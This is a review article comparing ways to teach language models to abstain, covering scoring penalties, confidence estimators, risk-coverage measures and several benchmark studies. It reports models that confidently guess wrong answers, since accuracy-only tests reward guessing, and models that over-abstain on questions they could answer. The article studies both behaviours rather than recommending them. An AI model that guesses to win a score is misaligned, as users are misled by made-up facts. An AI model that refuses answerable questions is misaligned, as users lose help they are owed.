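# Teaching language models to abstain: prompting, in-context examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

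## What is abstention, and how is it measured?

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer to a question. A language model abstains when it replies "I don't know" or points out that the question lacks information needed to answer it. The alternative is usually a guess. Models write fluently whether or not they can produce the right fact, so a wrong guess tends to look much like a right answer. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

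Long before language models, engineers built classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, with a "reject option" for doubtful cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) traced the subject back some sixty years. Unlike these classifiers, a language model can abstain by producing text such as "I don't know", so a prompt or further training can make it abstain more often. A model that declined every question would never be wrong but would be useless, and one that declined half its questions at random would be little better. How often a model abstains and how well it picks the questions to abstain on are therefore separate quantities, and a method can change one without changing the other.

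### Unanswerable questions, unknown questions and harmful requests

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values.

A question is unanswerable if nobody could answer it from the information at hand. The survey's examples include "What causes the symptoms?", which doesn't specify the symptoms, and "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", which no one can know yet. Another pairs a question about who moved to Hollywood in 2004 with a passage about a move to Holyrood, in Edinburgh. Questions with false premises are also unanswerable, such as who won an election that never took place.

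An unknown question has an answer, but the model being tested does not reliably produce it. Wen and colleagues give the example of the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German film and theatre director about whom a model may have seen little text. Another model might answer correctly. Unknown questions are therefore harder to study than unanswerable ones. A tester can label an unanswerable question once for all models, but must find out what each model gets right before labelling a question as unknown. Unknown questions also lack the wording that often shows a question is unanswerable.

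Wen and colleagues also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention, which is reasonable for a survey that covers safety. These refusals differ from factual abstention because a model that refuses to help with a crime may be able to give correct help. The refusal therefore does not show whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so research on factual abstention needs its own questions and measures.

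A response's wording can also make it unclear whether the model abstained. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, as when a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Most researchers ignore such distinctions in their experiments and classify every response as correct, wrong or abstained. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is a "false trichotomy", since a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or respond with a question, but they defend it as an improvement on classifying responses only as right or wrong.

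### What can change in training, and what afterwards

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some errors even if the corpus contains none. For example, a model can't infer a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, they predict that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of the birthdays. Wen and colleagues found research on teaching abstention in later stages of training, but none on teaching it during pretraining.

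Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on questions paired with desired responses, which it learns to reproduce. If some of those responses are "I don't know", the model learns to write that too. Preference training uses two responses to the same question, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely. A developer can mark "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer in one pair, and the correct answer as better than "I don't know" in another. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. A ternary reward has separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

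Other methods act at inference time, when the model is in use, and don't change its weights. An instruction in the prompt can ask the model to answer only if the question is answerable. In-context examples, which are pairs of questions and responses placed in the prompt, can show it some questions answered and others declined. Both influence what the model writes, whereas selective answering checks the answer afterward. A separate score estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the system withholds the answer if the score falls below a cut-off. An operator can change the cut-off without retraining anything.

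### When answering pays

All these methods need some standard for when silence is the better choice. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when this quantity is above zero, which is to say when

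p > L / (1 + L).

For L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 0.9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which is why Kalai and colleagues hold the usual right-or-wrong grading partly responsible for hallucination.

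To set the break-even point at a confidence threshold t, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 this gives 3, although the paper prints 2, evidently by mistake. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rescale the scores to 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. Dividing both by 1 − t gives 1 point and a penalty of t/(1 − t), so the decision whether to answer is the same.

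C. K. Chow published the optimal reject rule for pattern recognition in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so the classifier should answer when its best label has a probability above 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold L/(1 + L) again. When some errors are worse than others, the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is to reject whenever the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from rejecting.

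Chow's rule requires a classifier only to place each case on the correct side of a threshold. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the guarantee of optimality assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) regards as impossible to have in practice. The rule is simple to apply once p is known, so for a language model most of the difficulty is in obtaining p.

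### Estimating the chance of being right

A confidence estimator is any method that scores how likely a given answer is to be correct. Four such methods recur in the research. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on three small open models, uses all four.

Log-probability takes the least compute. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its answer. P(True) puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt for the same model, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as labels for that answer. Semantic entropy samples more answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A probe is a small classifier that predicts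 correctness from the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing its output.

Zhang and colleagues draw ten extra answers per question to measure semantic entropy, which multiplies the computation needed. Their probe adds almost no computation per new question, but it needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Terven and colleagues point out that checking agreement among samples cannot catch a consistent mistake. If a model gives the same false date ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, which indicates the highest possible confidence.

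A score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability. If right answers get 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but a system that withholds answers scoring below 0.75 would withhold nothing. Scores are calibrated when they match how often answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed only a good ranking, because one can use labelled test cases to find the cut-off that gives a desired error rate. Terven and colleagues needed probabilities they could compare with a stated threshold, so they fitted a curve on 500 separate question-and-answer pairs to convert raw scores into calibrated ones.

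### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of the 60 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. A model that answers nothing has zero coverage and no defined risk. Both figures depend on the questions chosen, and risk also depends on the grader. For example, Terven and colleagues graded by exact match against a list of accepted answers, which can mark a valid answer as wrong because the list omits it.

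A confidence estimator makes coverage adjustable. Suppose an estimator ranks a model's answers to ten questions, and from most to least confident they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Releasing the top three gives 30% coverage and zero risk. Releasing the top six gives 60% coverage and a risk of about 17%, or one error in six. Releasing all ten gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off produces the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). A lower curve is better. An estimator that scored answers at random would, on average, give a flat line at 40%.

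Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that such a curve can fall steeply. Their image classifier was right about 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They cut its error rate to 0.9% by withholding the least confident 21% of its answers, which left a coverage of 79%. Free-text questions about the world are harder, and a language model's curve may not fall as steeply.

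The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that an estimator gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, so a poor model with an excellent ranking can still have a high risk at any useful coverage.

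### Why a single score misleads

Zhang and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem. Model A answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. Model B answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all the questions, A answers 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95% correctly and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% wrongly, while B answers 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% correctly and 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% wrongly.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better on this measure |
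|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% | B |
| Risk (wrong answers among those given) | 1% | 10% | A |
| Accuracy (correct answers among all questions) | 4.95% | 72% | B |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers among all questions) | 0.05% | 8% | A |

B has the better accuracy, but A has the better hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues explain that accuracy implicitly treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate treats it like a right one. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy scores an abstention halfway between the two, which gives B 64 points and A 4.9.

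Stating a penalty makes explicit how heavily wrong answers count, but the choice of penalty still affects which model ranks higher. With L = 3, model B earns 72 − 24 = 48 points per hundred questions and model A earns 4.8. With L = 9, B earns 72 − 72 = 0 and A earns 4.5, so the order reverses again. The second comparison may underrate B, which could perhaps score higher under the heavier penalty by answering fewer questions. The table doesn't rule out that B's most confident 5% of answers are also 99% correct.

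A model can lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. Suppose model B withholds a random half of its answers. Its hallucination rate drops from 8% to 4%, but its accuracy also halves, from 72% to 36%. Its risk stays at 10%, because random withholding removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A falling hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has taught a model anything about its own errors.

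Tests built around unanswerable questions have a similar problem. Wen and colleagues list several measures, including abstention recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained. A model that declines everything scores 100%. They also list a measure of excessive caution, the share of answerable questions that the model declines. This is useful, but it doesn't distinguish questions the model would have got right from questions it would have got wrong, and only declining the former is over-abstention in the strict sense. To separate them, a tester has to make the model answer without the option of abstaining and check its answers.

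A fairer comparison, called matched coverage, compares risk at the same coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, about 10% of the released answers were wrong when the cut-off was based on the network's own output score, compared with more than 20% when it was based on a score obtained by rerunning the network with random parts switched off. The network and the coverage were the same, so the whole difference came from how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones.

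Comparing language models takes an extra step because selective answering produces a curve of risk against coverage, while a model trained to abstain usually gives a single point, at whatever coverage its training produced. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the trained model's risk with the curve's risk at the same coverage. The trained model may also have become better at answering, so they split any remaining difference in risk into answering ability (how many questions a method gets right) and distinguishing ability (how accurately it picks out the answers that would be wrong).

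## How often do models abstain without special help?

Ordinary chat models sometimes abstain even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, but how often depends heavily on the question. On a broad collection of unanswerable questions, the leading models of 2024 abstained about two-thirds of the time when they should have. On obscure factual questions, one OpenAI model abstained 1% of the time and another 52%.

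### Testing models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in all. The researchers, who work at Meta, took most of the datasets from earlier studies and built three themselves. Some questions have a definite answer, while others call for abstention because they involve facts nobody knows, false premises, possibly outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context or unclear intent. For example, a dog owner might say that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

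Kirichenko and colleagues built the three new datasets from well-known mathematics and science tests. They chose questions that begin with some background and added a copy of each with the background deleted. A model should solve the original and point out that the copy is missing information.

A response counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for clarification, corrects a false premise or attaches a clear caveat to an answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model with 8 billion weights, judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. The judge's prompt included the label showing whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label could be wrong. If the judge relied on the label in borderline cases, every model would look better than it is. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little.

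The main measure is abstention recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, and found it close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely declined questions that had an answer. This doesn't show that the models can detect their own wrong answers. In most of these datasets the reason to abstain is a flaw in the question, which a model can learn to spot without any information about gaps in its own knowledge.

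### Differences between questions and between models

Recall ranged from nearly 100% to nearly zero depending on the dataset. The models did best on a set of questions about future events and unsolved problems, and worst on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. The wording of a question about the future usually makes it clear that nobody can answer it. The MediQ questions still came with a list of possible answers, which may have made them look like ordinary exam questions.

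The averages across datasets were much closer together. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest recall at 71%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 69%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 67% and OpenAI's o1 66%. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. On the school mathematics questions, models that solved more problems also abstained more often when information was missing, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less.

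Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect. In Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct family, recall was 66% with 8 billion weights, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. But in another family they tested, Tülu 3, recall was much higher in the finished 70B model (66%) than in the finished 8B model (51%). Size evidently made little difference to Llama's own chat models, but this does not hold for every training method.

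### What each stage of training did

The Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1 base models, which have only been pretrained. They then go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks where a program can check the response. The developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure the effect of each stage. In the table, accuracy is measured on the questions that have an answer.

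| Model after each stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference training raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning raised the larger model's recall by 8 points but didn't improve the smaller one's. It sharply reduced recall on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data included few such questions. The overall gains may be somewhat inflated because the Tülu training data contained examples from CoCoNot, one of the sources of AbstentionBench's questions.

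The final stage lowered average recall by 1 or 2 points. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model only for checkable correct answers affects how it handles questions that have no such answer. The drop fits that explanation but is very small.

The drop was much larger in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper compared two of these models with the chat models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. The recall of s1.1 32B was 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points. Relative to the chat models' recall, the drops were 30% and 39%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points.

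Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. In some responses, s1.1 made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Letting it write more before answering generally raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed level or fell. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the intermediate steps as well as the answer, so uncertainty often appeared in those steps but not in the final response.

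These comparisons involve only two pairs of models, and o1, which also reasons before answering, had a recall within 3 points of GPT-4o's. So reasoning training can greatly reduce abstention but doesn't always do so. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised recall in both kinds of model with a longer system prompt, so the unprompted figures are not the highest these models can reach.

### Measuring how well a model picks its abstentions

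Recall on unanswerable questions shows little about whether a model declines the factual questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of this called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

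Neither probability can be estimated from a single response, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two runs. In the first, the model may answer or abstain. In the second, a different prompt makes it answer the questions it declined. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model abstained in the first run and whether its eventual answer was wrong.

The next step is to assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's inclination to abstain and one for difficulty. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model abstains when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. If r is the share of questions on which it abstains, and μ is the share it gets wrong when it answers everything, the cut-offs are

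τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That leaves ρ as the only unknown. Pan and colleagues find the value that makes the four observed counts most likely, then convert it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, and it abstains on 50, including 35 it would have got wrong. Then ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If it chose the 50 at random, they would include about 25 it would have got wrong, and the index would be about 0. If it abstained on exactly the 50 it would have got wrong, the index would be 1.

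If a more cautious prompt makes the same model abstain on 75 questions, with ρ unchanged, it answers 25 and gets about 20 right. Risk falls from 30% to about 20%, and accuracy over all the questions falls from 35% to about 20%, but the index is still 0.57. The index can stay stable when the abstention rate changes because a prompt that only moves the cut-off for abstaining doesn't change the order of the questions.

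To check this shortcut, Pan and colleagues also sampled 100 responses per question and estimated the probability of abstaining directly. Across models, the index correlated at about 0.85 with the AUROC computed from those samples. Two runs therefore seem to provide much of the same information as 100 samples, although a stable estimate of the index requires about 25% more questions than ordinary accuracy measures.

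They computed the index for 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions written to be difficult for leading models. These selected results show how little the abstention rate alone reveals:

| Model | Share of questions declined | Risk (wrong answers among those given) | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 63% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 42% | 0.52 |
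| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74% | 80% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 83% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 41% | 86% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 64% | 0.28 |

Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM-4.5-Air declined about as many questions, but the questions Qwen declined matched its errors far better. Even the mildest of Pan and colleagues' prompts told the model to answer only if confident, so these rates don't show how often models abstain unaided. That instruction probably helps explain why some models declined so much.

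### Is the index an intrinsic property of a model?

Pan and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) describe the index as capturing "a stable, intrinsic aspect of model knowledge calibration". They mean a property of the model that does not depend on its accuracy, its abstention rate or the wording of the prompt.

The data mostly support the claim that the index stays stable when the prompt wording changes. Five models were each given four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean for the abstention rate and 9% for the index. Gemma 3 12B was the exception. Its index had a standard deviation of 23% of the mean, and the gap between its most and least cautious runs was 42% of its average index. Its result on the full SimpleQA set also looks unreliable, because the reported index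 of 0.25 lies outside the 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The evidence of stability under different prompts therefore comes from four models on one dataset.

Accuracy also accounts for only about 24% of the variation in the index between models, so a model can answer many factual questions correctly and still be bad at declining the ones it will get wrong.

The index is much less stable across tasks. Pan and colleagues computed it for five models on four further sets of questions. The average index was 0.48 on the set that asks for facts from Wikipedia. The other three sets supply a passage, and the average was 0.56 when the passage contained a false statement, 0.32 when it lacked the answer and 0.24 when it contradicted itself.

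The ranking of the models also changed with the type of passage. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest index with false passages (0.70) and the lowest with contradictory ones (0.17), while Mistral Large had the lowest with false passages (0.38) and the highest with contradictory ones (0.34). These comparisons are imperfect because the contradictory and incomplete passages have no correct answers to check, so Pan and colleagues had to mix those questions with an equal number of Wikipedia questions to compute an index. Even so, if the index measured a property of the model alone, these two models should not have swapped places.

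Pan and colleagues also measured how well the rankings agreed across eight settings, using a statistic that equals 1 when every ranking is identical. Rankings by the index scored 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random rankings and about 0.87 for rankings by accuracy. After they removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index scored 0.49 and the other measures fell to between 0.30 and 0.39. The index therefore carries some information that the others lack, but the agreement is only moderate. Four of the eight settings used the same SimpleQA questions with different prompts, which should have made agreement easier.

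The data fit the narrower claim that the index describes how well a model chooses which questions to abstain on within a given type. The index also isn't necessarily fixed, although it is called "intrinsic". Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its index better than its size did, and they attribute this to differences in training. If they are right, further training might change the index, but their experiments didn't test this because they varied only the prompt.

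### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of the way developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and about 70 if it guesses at random on them.

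Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine grade this way, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response that contains a made-up fact. They argue that adding a separate test for hallucination would therefore change little if developers continue to choose models by their scores on the other tests.

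The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it only shows what a model should do to maximise its score. Whether it explains what trained models do is a further question. Kalai and colleagues point to two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, using figures published with GPT-5 in 2025:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

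Accuracy ranks o4-mini slightly above the newer model, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy can therefore favour the model that guesses more. The comparison can't show that accuracy-based testing made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. But OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy, which shows that developers can resist the incentive to build models that guess.

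The risk was 54% for the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 76% for o4-mini. Abstaining at random would not have changed the risk, so gpt-5-thinking-mini must either abstain more often on questions it would get wrong or be able to answer more questions correctly. Finding out which would require making it answer every question.

The Tülu models come closer to an experiment, because Kirichenko and colleagues could compare the same model before and after a stage that rewarded correct answers. Recall fell, consistent with the incentive argument, but only by 1 or 2 points. The far larger drops in the two reasoning models also fit the argument, but they are less direct evidence because one of those models, R1 Distill, was made by training Llama on a larger model's output. Preference training raised recall by 10 points, so later training does not always push a model toward guessing. The incentive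 is a plausible contributor, but nobody has measured how much of the guessing it causes.

### Results for more recent models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the argument on four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again using questions from SimpleQA. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and all four developers have since released newer models.

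The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple form of selective answering, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system released the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. All four models gave fewer wrong answers this way, but their accuracy also fell because some of the withheld answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a check that prevented errors. This shows that the incentive applies to recent models, but not that any developer acted on it.

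Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with the scoring rule written into the prompt. When the rule was equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at that penalty means more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors. But these models answered many questions they should have declined, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

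## Do instructions and examples in the prompt help?

Asking a model to abstain usually makes it abstain more often, in some tests several times as often. Adding examples increased abstention in some experiments and reduced it in others, probably partly because some prompts included examples of declining a question while others included only answers. Most of these experiments also provide more evidence about how often models abstained than about whether they abstained on the right questions.

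### Four ways to ask for abstention

The table gives an invented prompt of each kind, all built around the same question.

| Kind of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | "Which river runs through Tartu, Estonia? If you aren't sure, you may say that you don't know." |
| Stern warning | "Which river runs through Tartu, Estonia? A wrong answer could do serious harm. If you have any doubt at all, do not answer." |
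| Added option | "Which river runs through Tartu, Estonia? (1) Narva (2) Emajõgi (3) Pärnu (4) I don't know" |
| In-context examples | "Capital of Kenya? Nairobi. Founder of the first bakery in Kisumu? I don't know. River that runs through Tartu, Estonia?" |

Telling a model that it may abstain leaves it to decide when to do so, unless the prompt also lists cases such as false premises and missing details. Warning it that errors are serious doesn't specify how serious, unlike stating a numerical penalty or confidence threshold. Adding an "I don't know" option makes abstaining as easy as choosing any other answer, but this suits only multiple-choice questions.

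In-context examples don't have to include abstentions. Developers often put solved questions in a prompt just to improve accuracy, and some researchers have tested whether such examples also affect abstention. Prompts can also combine instructions with one or both kinds of example, so an experiment named after one of these may test two or three.

### Added options and warnings

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested six models on Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and 1,000 from Pop-QA, which asks for simple facts about people and works. They wrote the other 900, about the scales of South Indian classical music.

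Every question has five options, one of which is "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, so the abstention option became the right choice. These questions are unanswerable only because the correct answer isn't listed. A model that knows the answer can choose "None of the above" because it is missing, while a model that has no idea should choose the same option. A model can therefore score highly by knowing the subject, without recognizing when it doesn't know an answer.

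Some of the results fit this reading. With no encouragement to abstain, GPT-4 Turbo answered 91% of the intact Pop-QA questions correctly and chose the abstention option on 84% of the altered ones. On the music questions, it answered 48% of the intact ones correctly and abstained on 33% of the altered ones. MMLU fits less well, since GPT-4 Turbo answered 77% of the intact questions correctly but abstained on only 26% of the altered ones. Many MMLU questions ask for the best description of something, so a wrong option may look acceptable once the right one is gone.

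The option alone clearly wasn't enough to stop models guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it on just 2% of the altered MMLU questions.

Madhusudhan and colleagues then added a warning that wrong answers could have "extreme negative impacts" and an instruction to abstain at the slightest suspicion of not knowing. GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate rose from 26% to 39% on the altered MMLU questions and from 84% to 98% on the altered Pop-QA questions. Its accuracy on the intact questions fell by only 2 points on MMLU and 4 on Pop-QA.

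The warning had a far stronger effect on Mistral 7B, the smallest of the six models. Its abstention rate on the altered Pop-QA questions rose from 51% to 97%, but its accuracy on the intact ones fell from 84% to 49% because it declined many questions that it had answered correctly without the warning.

Making the warning harsher doesn't reliably increase abstention. One version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined if the model made mistakes. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate on the altered MMLU questions slightly further, to 44%, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 71% with the ordinary warning to 30%. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the longer, more complicated text confused the smaller models.

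Asking GPT-4 Turbo to write out its reasoning, with no warning in the prompt, raised its abstention rate on the altered MMLU questions from 26% to 39% and its accuracy on the intact ones from 77% to 81%. Working through a problem may help the model notice that its answer isn't among the options. The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any rating of 3 or below as an abstention. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate only to 31%, and across the models it was no more reliable than the plain prompt.

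### Five examples, two models

Madhusudhan and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with five solved examples in the prompt, using only GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B. The table shows the results with and without the ordinary warning. The paper gives the abstention rate for all questions and for the altered ones. Half of the questions were altered, so the rate for the intact ones can be calculated from these two figures.

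| Model and prompt | Abstained, altered questions | Abstained, intact questions | Correct, intact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 26% | 2% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 34% | 4% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning | 39% | 3% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning and five examples | 40% | 5% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 19% | 9% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 19% | 13% | 46% |
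| Mistral 7B, warning | 71% | 57% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B, warning and five examples | 47% | 17% | 40% |

The examples helped GPT-4 Turbo most in the plain setup, where they raised abstention on the altered questions by 8 points and accuracy on the intact ones by 3. When the prompt included the warning, they raised abstention by only about 1 point.

For Mistral 7B in the plain setup, the examples did not change how often the model abstained on altered questions. With the warning, they cut abstention on altered questions from 71% to 47%, but they cut it even more on intact questions, from 57% to 17%, and the model gave many more correct answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues count the drop on altered questions as harm and conclude that smaller models may be better off without examples. But the model separated altered questions from intact ones better with the examples, since the gap between the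 two abstention rates widened from 14 points to 30.

The results for risk were less favourable. Adding the examples to the warning raised the share of Mistral 7B's answers that were wrong from 63% to 71%. Coverage also rose, from 36% to 68%, so the two risk figures aren't directly comparable. The examples made Mistral 7B abstain less often, but the data don't establish that they made it worse at choosing when to abstain.

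Madhusudhan and colleagues don't say whether any of the five examples in this test had the abstention option as its answer. They present the test as a preliminary experiment, and because it included only one model of each size, it can't show that size caused the difference.

### Similar solved questions in medicine

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of in-context examples. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has about 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, half from MedQA, which is based on professional licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions.

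The researchers prepared four versions of each question. The first was the original, and the second added an option to abstain. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact a reader would most need to answer the question and rewrote the question without it. The fourth omitted that fact and added the option to abstain. The basic prompt stated that only one option was correct and asked the model to make its "best effort" to select it, which does little to encourage abstention.

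In one condition, each prompt also included the four solved training questions most similar to the test question. Machcha and colleagues describe the resulting gains in abstention as negligible.

The content of these examples matters a great deal. When the test questions were intact, the examples offered the option to abstain, but it was never the correct answer. When the test questions had a fact missing, abstention was the correct answer to about a quarter of the questions in the example pool. If selection by similarity took no account of the answer, a four-example prompt would contain one abstention on average, and nearly a third of the prompts would contain none.

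Even the examples with abstentions were a poor guide to when to abstain. Machcha and colleagues removed a fact from half of the examples in the pool, then picked half of these at random and changed their answers to "Abstain". The other incomplete examples kept their original answers. A model could therefore see one incomplete question declined and another answered, with nothing to indicate why.

Although the overall effect is small, individual models also show large changes in opposite directions. The following figures show abstention on MedQA for four small open models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

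| Model | Intact, no examples | Intact, four examples | Fact missing, no examples | Fact missing, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 12% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13% | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8% | 6% | 13% | 29% |

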